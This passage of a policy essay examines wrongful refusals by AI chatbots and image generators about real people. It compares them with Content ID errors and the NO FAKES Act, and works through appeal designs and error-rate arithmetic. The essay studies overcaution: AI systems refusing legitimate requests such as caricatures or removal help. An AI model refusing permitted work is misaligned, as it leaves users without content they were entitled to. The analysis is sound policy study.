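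The requester may also not know what to argue. Suppose a newspaper's designer asks for a caricature of Joan Pritchard, the invented finance minister, picking a taxpayer's pocket, and the system declines without a reason. It may have refused because of her name, the accusation of theft or the possibility that the picture would look real. The designer could answer any of these objections, but needs to know which one applied.

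A user's need for the content may also pass within minutes. If a newspaper page goes to press at six, an answer at seven is useless. Even the German one-week limit is far too long for a teacher who wants a picture for the next lesson.

An AI refusal also involves no claimant who might concede the appeal or fail to reply. The AI developer wrote the rule, applied it and would judge the appeal.

Developers have built more tools for the people whom requests are about, such as OpenAI's opt-out and data-removal forms, than for the users who make the requests. A user whose request is refused can mark the reply as bad or reword the request. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also let people appeal account suspensions. But no large developer appears to offer a formal appeal against a single refusal, with a deadline and a reasoned answer.

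A developer could adapt Germany's rule for requests that can do little harm. It could publish a list of presumably permitted uses, such as obvious cartoons of politicians or officials' office phone numbers, and prevent its filters from blocking them without a specific reason. Applying the rule to a realistic video of Pritchard confessing to a bribe would be dangerous, because the requester could download and share it before anyone reviewed it.

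### Four designs

| Design | Speed | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reason and immediate second review | Seconds | Ordinary requests near the boundary | People with harmful requests can use it too |
| Human review | Hours or days | News, court cases, research | Cost, and loss of privacy |
| Complaints that change the rule | Weeks | Errors that affect many people | Too late for the person who complains |
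| Challenge by the subject | Hours to weeks | Harmful content that the system allowed | The subject may never learn of it |

**A stated reason and a second review** would have helped the newspaper's designer. If the system had given its reason, that the picture might pass for a photograph, the designer could have asked for an ink drawing. If the system had misread the request, a second model could have reviewed the whole conversation and decided again. The second model should differ from the first, because the same model with the same information tends to repeat its mistake.

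The filter in the earlier example made 90 correct refusals and 99 wrong ones. Suppose everyone appeals, and the second model reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. About 79 legitimate requests then go through, along with four or five harmful ones. Precision rises from 48% to 81%, and recall falls from 90% to about 86%.

An instant second chance is well worth offering for biographical questions, where a miss does half as much harm as a wrongful refusal. For intimate images, where a miss does 100 times as much harm, the additional misses do about 450 units of harm and the corrected refusals prevent only 79. The developer should therefore not offer an instant second chance for intimate images. It can still name the rule, since "this system does not make nude pictures of real people" doesn't help an abuser get around it, though a more detailed explanation might.

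**Human review** suits requests where the right answer depends on documents. For example, a broadcaster that wants to reconstruct a real confession made in a courtroom without cameras can send the transcript and a script with a permanent label. A model can read both, but a human reviewer can also telephone the court to check the transcript. The reviewer's approval needs to override every layer of the system that could refuse the request, and the broadcaster needs to know the deadline for an answer before it plans the programme.

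The number of reviewers a developer needs depends on how many people appeal. If a system refuses 100,000 requests a month about real people and users appeal 1% of them, one reviewer who can handle 1,200 cases a month is enough. If they appeal 44%, the rate at which creators contested takedowns in the experiment with an independent body, the developer needs about 37 reviewers. The developer could limit appeals to urgent or important uses, but it should define these by what the requester wants to do. If it accepts appeals only from recognised news organisations, a local blogger with the same story and evidence will be unable to appeal.

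Individual appeals of either kind can correct only the mistakes that people appeal. If people appeal 1% of 100,000 wrong refusals and 70% of those appeals succeed, the developer corrects 700. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 1,000. Making appeals easier would do more. With a 44% appeal rate and the same success rate, the developer would correct 30,800, but more than two-thirds of the mistakes would remain.

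**Complaints that change the rule** can help people who never complain. Suppose a fifth of those 100,000 wrong refusals come from one blocked name that many people share. If the users affected by that block appeal as often as everyone else, about 200 of the 1,000 appeals will concern that name, which should be enough for somebody to notice. Correcting the block prevents 20,000 wrong refusals a month, nearly 30 times as many as individual appeals correct.

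Content ID offers a precedent for an appeal that does more than end the disputed claim. Removing the faulty reference file behind the claim also helps people who didn't know they could object.

A developer should test a new rule before adopting it, because a change that allows more caricatures might also allow more fake confessions. It should also not let the number of complaints decide whether to change a rule. Organised fans can file thousands about one singer, while people who share a name with an obscure criminal may file none. Random audits are better at finding errors that nobody reports.

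**A challenge by the subject** deals with the opposite mistake. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself could send it to the developer, which would check whether its system had made the picture. If it had, the developer could act against the account, block similar requests and search for other pictures of her from the same user. The developer could not recall the copies, so she would also need to ask the sites hosting them to take them down. If the user had removed every trace of the picture's origin, the developer might be unable to tell whether its system had made it.

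The European figures support giving subjects this right, because Appeals Centre Europe overturned decisions to leave content up even more often than decisions to remove it. They also show that a right to complain does little if the company can ignore the result. The developer should commit to a deadline and publish how often it acts on successful challenges.

The user who made the picture needs a chance to reply before losing their account. The Take It Down Act does not give uploaders this protection. Without that chance, Pritchard could report the caricature as a deceptive fake and get the designer banned. The reviewer should judge the caricature by the same published rule that applies to refusals, and should tell Pritchard the decision but not who asked for the caricature.

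## How far the comparison with copyright holds

Audits and appeals modelled on copyright will help an AI developer only if its refusals go wrong for similar reasons. The argument for expecting this is short:

1. Copyright filters make certain kinds of error, and certain causes produce them.
2. Those causes are also present when AI systems refuse content about real people.
3. AI refusals should therefore go wrong in similar ways.

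The copyright record supports the claim about copyright filters well. The conclusion about AI systems concerns the kinds of error they make, not their rates. It is only probable, because a developer could share a cause of error with YouTube but have something else that offsets it. Most of the doubt is about whether the causes are the same.

### Whether the same causes are present

Like copyright filters, AI systems often lack the fact that determines whether content is acceptable. This problem is worst when they need to know whether a person consented, smaller when they need to know whether a claim is true, and smallest when they need to know whether the content is satire, since that is often clear from the wording.

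Most people affected by an error don't complain, and complaints are probably even rarer for AI refusals than for copyright claims, because rewording a request is easier than disputing a claim.

The comparison is more doubtful for incentives. According to Grosse Ruse-Khan's legal analysis of Content ID, *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* (2020), platforms tend to enforce too many claims out of caution. YouTube also appears to profit from enforcement by keeping 40–50% of the advertising income from claimed videos. An AI developer, however, earns nothing by refusing and may lose a subscriber. It may still refuse too much if it fears lawsuits, but xAI's experience with Grok shows that a developer can also refuse far too little.

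Incomplete registers and false claims affect only the developers that let them in, for example through an opt-out list.

### Withheld content instead of diverted income

Rights holders chose to earn advertising income from videos rather than block them in more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, TorrentFreak reports, and YouTube had paid them over $12 billion of this income by the end of 2024. Grosse Ruse-Khan objects that uploaders still lose, because other people profit from what they made. But viewers can still watch those videos, whereas an AI refusal leaves the requester without any content to share.

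A wrongful refusal leaves the user with nothing, while a mistaken copyright claim may only divert a few cents to a record label. This difference makes each wrongful refusal more harmful, but it doesn't make such refusals more common. It may even make them rarer, because a developer may lose customers over them, whereas the label has little reason to adjust its matching settings.

AI systems also have more alternatives to a flat refusal. A chatbot can give the mayor's office number and withhold the private one. An image generator can produce an ink drawing of Joan Pritchard, the invented finance minister, instead of a realistic picture. Suppose the generator receives 1,000 borderline requests for realistic pictures, 800 of them legitimate. If it refuses them all, it turns down 800 legitimate requests. If it offers drawings instead, and a drawing would be enough for 500 of those 800, only 300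 legitimate requests go unmet.

Content ID also has an option between allowing and blocking, but it only changes who gets paid. A developer that uses partial answers and stylised pictures well should therefore make fewer serious errors than a filter that can only block. It still needs to count the 300 people who would not appear in a log of refusals.

### Acting before the output exists

A platform can examine a finished video, along with its title and the channel that posted it. A classifier that reads only the prompt has to predict what the system would produce. The prompt "Joan Pritchard at a police station" could produce a picture of her opening the building or of officers arresting her.

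Suppose 1,000 people send that prompt and 50 of the resulting pictures would break the rules. A prompt filter has to treat all 1,000 requests alike, so it either wrongly refuses 950 or lets 50 bad pictures through. If the developer instead generates the pictures and checks them with a filter that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, the filter wrongly blocks 19 pictures and misses 5 bad ones.

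Refusing before generation makes AI systems more error-prone, but developers can prevent many of the extra errors by also checking outputs. According to Hoag and colleagues, Google's guidelines describe safeguards for celebrities both before and after generation. An output check still can't determine where the user will post the picture or what caption will go with it. Refusing requests for nude pictures of real people before generation does little harm, because almost every possible output would break the rules.

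### The developer's own policy instead of an outside claim

Copyright filters usually act for somebody who gains from the claim. Most AI refusals involve no such claimant, so nobody can collect money by inventing a claim, and a restaurant owner can't use an ordinary refusal to silence a critic. This should make AI refusals less error-prone, except where outsiders can cause a block through opt-outs or legal threats.

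The lack of a claimant in AI refusals has drawbacks too. Claimants sometimes know things that the platform does not, such as who holds a licence, and they can drop a claim that is wrong. Grosse Ruse-Khan describes large platforms as "functional sovereigns", which write rules, enforce them through software and judge the disputes. This fits an AI developer even better than it fits YouTube, which leaves many of its decisions to claimants.

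A mistake in one rights holder's Content ID settings affects videos that match that owner's works, while a mistake in an AI developer's policy can affect every user who makes a certain kind of request. If the developer finds out about the mistake, it can correct it for everyone at once.

### Reading context

Language models can use information that a fingerprint ignores, and this is the best reason to expect fewer errors from AI refusals. How much it helps depends on how often the request contains the deciding fact. Let *m* be the share of permissible requests that lack it, *h* the share of those that the system refuses, and *k* the share it refuses among the rest. Then:

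false positive rate = *mh* + (1 − *m*)*k*

If *m* is 10%, *h* is 30% and *k* is 0.5%, the rate is 3.45%. If better reading by the model halves *k*, the rate falls only to about 3.2%. If the developer instead finds the missing fact in half of the cases that lack it, for instance by asking for a document or searching the news, the rate falls to about 2%.

Users also supply context that may be false. Suppose 10% of requests for a certain kind of picture come from hoaxers and are impermissible, and the rest come from honest users. If 40% of honest users say they are making satire and only 10% of hoaxers do, a request that mentions satire has a 2.7% chance of being impermissible. If hoaxers learn to claim satire as often as honest users do, the chance returns to 10%, and the claim no longer helps to identify impermissible requests.

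Extra detail can even increase refusals. Hoag and colleagues added details such as a celebrity's occupation to their prompts, and caution that this may have triggered the filters more often. Such details help a system recognise a person but don't indicate what the picture is for.

### No register of consent

A musician can register a song once, and the recording stays the same. Consent is much harder to register because it depends on the use and can change. An actress may agree to appear in a friend's comedy video but object to an advertisement that uses the same picture of her face. A register of faces, like YouTube's, can identify her but can't list every use she would accept.

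A register of facts that are of public interest is even harder to imagine. Pritchard's loan, for example, may become important when she proposes a new banking law, and no official could have listed it in advance.

This difference should make AI refusals more error-prone when the right decision depends on consent or public interest. Sensible defaults for intimate pictures and obvious cartoons avoid some of these errors.

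### The NO FAKES Act

A bill before the US Congress would apply a procedure much like copyright's to realistic imitations of people. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would give everyone a federal right over "digital replicas" of their voice and likeness. These are highly realistic, computer-generated representations that people can readily identify. The right would last at least ten years after death, and heirs could extend it to as many as 70 by continuing to use the person's likeness publicly.

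To stay clear of liability, a platform for users' uploads would have to do two things after a valid notice:

1. Remove the replica as soon as is technologically and practically feasible.
2. Remove later uploads that match its digital fingerprint.

The bill defines a digital fingerprint as an identifier so specific that two different pieces of material are "effectively certain" not to share it. The platform may choose the technology, and the bill creates no broader duty to monitor uploads.

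In a one-page guide for creators about the previous version of the NO FAKES Act, EFF (2025) warned that platforms would also filter for partial matches, and that no filter can tell whether the law protects a post in its context. Some readers of Techdirt's *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed* replied that the bill's definition of a fingerprint was much narrower than that. The readers' interpretation of what the bill requires is better, but a cautious platform could still use a broader filter. CCIA, a trade association whose members would bear some of the cost, says that content identification is expensive and often produces false positives.

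Even a perfect fingerprint would not solve the problem EFF raises about context. Suppose someone posts a fake video of Pritchard confessing to a bribe, and she has it removed. A reporter then uploads the same file under the heading "This video is fake". The bill exempts replicas in genuine news reports, but the file matches the one removed, and the platform's duty to remove matching uploads has no separate exception for news.

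The bill's penalties also favour removal. A platform could owe $25,000 for each unauthorised replica it left up if it had made a good-faith effort to comply, and up to $750,000 if it had not. The bill sets no penalty for taking down a lawful video. A platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages, but one that reasonably mistook an infringing replica for satire would not get that reduction.

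EFF (2025) described what supporters of digital replica laws could learn from copyright. It argued that an earlier version of the bill had weaker safeguards than the copyright procedure, even though platforms would find false notices harder to recognise than false copyright notices. EFF added elsewhere that a platform has no way to confirm whether someone authorised a replica.

The 2026 bill addresses some of these objections. Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice could owe at least $25,000, and a sender who fails to consider in good faith whether an exception applies would be treated as acting knowingly. This is much stricter than copyright law, under which the Lenz case protected senders whose beliefs were sincere but unreasonable. The uploader could send a counter-notice, and the platform could restore the material after 14 days unless somebody sues. However, the uploader would have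 to sign the counter-notice in front of a notary, while the person who demanded the removal could sign electronically.

The exceptions are also disputed. They cover news, biography, commentary and satire, but not sexually explicit replicas. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, objects to the requirement that satire and criticism be "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, because an offended politician can always deny that they are. One senator said in committee that the law was needed to stop an AI-made advertisement attacking a congresswoman because it "was not satire". University of Akron's *NO FAKES Act*, a law-school blog post on an earlier version, viewed the bill more favourably and suggested that every exception depend on whether the replica deceives people. Software could apply that test more easily, because a video's realism can be judged from the video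 alone, unlike its value to the public. The test would still fail for the reporter's upload, where only the heading prevents deception.

The NO FAKES Act would affect AI refusals less than these arguments suggest. It would make people liable for sharing replicas publicly, not for generating them in private. It would also exempt AI tools unless their makers design or market them mainly to imitate specific people without permission. EFF's comparison is therefore strong evidence about the risks of platform takedowns but only indirect evidence about what an image generator will refuse. The comparison would apply more directly to a developer that also ran a public feed of users' videos.

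The NO FAKES Act is still a bill. Its sponsors introduced the current version, the fourth in roughly three years, on 20 May 2026 (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June (Office of Senator Blackburn, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn asked the full Senate to pass it without a vote, which any one senator can prevent. Ted Cruz, who had voted for it in committee, objected that it might catch satire from sites such as The Onion (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Blackburn replied that the bill was aimed at scams and did not threaten free speech. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

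### Which harms people can undo

The threshold for refusing intimate images is so low because nobody can recall a fake nude once it has spread, whereas a copyright claimant who takes a musician's advertising income by mistake can pay it back.

People whose requests are refused can also try another service, which many uploaders cannot do. If three image generators each refuse a harmless caricature 20% of the time, and their decisions are independent, all three will refuse it only 0.8% of the time. But if they follow the same policy and make the same mistakes, all three will refuse it 20% of the time.

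People with harmful requests can try other tools too. If three generators each independently stop 95% of such requests, a request tried on all three has about a 14% chance of getting through at least one. Three downloadable models in Hoag and colleagues' test refused nothing, so a determined abuser with a suitable computer may not need to search for long. Alternatives therefore reduce both the harm of a wrongful refusal and the benefit of a correct one. If they halve both, the best threshold does not change. They favour stricter refusals only if honest users find substitutes more easily than abusers do. That seems likely when the abusers act on impulse, but unlikely when they trade in such pictures.

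Some wrongful refusals are also impossible to repair. A voter may need an answer about a candidate before the polls close. If a woman asks a chatbot how to get a fake nude of herself removed and it refuses because of the word "nude", she loses time while the picture spreads. The difference in reversibility justifies a low threshold for refusing to make intimate images, but not for refusing every request that mentions them.

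### The arguments for and against the comparison

The best argument for the comparison is that the Content ID audit attributed errors more to trolls and access rules than to the matching technology, so better technology alone may not prevent the same errors. A language model can interpret content far better than a fingerprint matcher, but it can't take account of a consent form that nobody has uploaded, and its use doesn't make users more likely to report errors. A cruder check can also override the model, as apparently happened with the name "David Mayer".

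The best argument against the comparison is that much of the copyright record depends on people who have no counterpart in an ordinary refusal. It involves no claimants, so there are no trolls or rejected disputes, and no register that gives large labels an advantage over small ones. The comparison then supports only the general point that systems make mistakes when they lack information, which was already known. Developers can also measure their own errors directly, and OpenAI's over-refusal tests are better evidence about its systems than any data from YouTube.

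This objection rules out predicting error rates from copyright, but it is a weaker reason not to use the copyright record to decide what to check. OpenAI's published rates did not show whether the errors fell on people who shared a name with somebody famous, or how the system treated opt-outs. The copyright record gives developers good reasons to check both. It also becomes more relevant when a developer adds a list, a complaint form or a deadline for removal.

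### The condition behind each lesson

| Copyright lesson | Condition it needs | Do AI refusals meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising something does not settle whether its use is allowed | The deciding facts lie outside the item | Yes for consent, partly for truth and satire, rarely for nude pictures of real people |
| Few complaints do not show few errors | Most people who suffer an error stay silent | Yes, probably more than in copyright |
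| An accurate filter can still be wrong in most of its refusals | Impermissible requests are rare | Usually, but probably not for Grok's image tool in early 2026 |
| One threshold does not suit all content | The harm from each mistake varies widely | Yes, more than in copyright |
| Companies remove too much when only misses cost them money | Someone makes them pay for misses but not for wrongful refusals | Depends on the law, the product and the competition |
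| Registers protect people with staff and money best | Protection depends on enrolling | Only with opt-out lists and face registers |
| Easy claims attract false ones | An outsider can cause a block cheaply and gains from it | Only with opt-outs, complaints and legal threats |
| An interested party makes a poor judge | Whoever made the decision also hears the appeal | Yes, though the judge is the developer and not a claimant |
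| Individual appeals leave most errors in place | Few people appeal | Almost certainly, since most refusals have no formal appeal |
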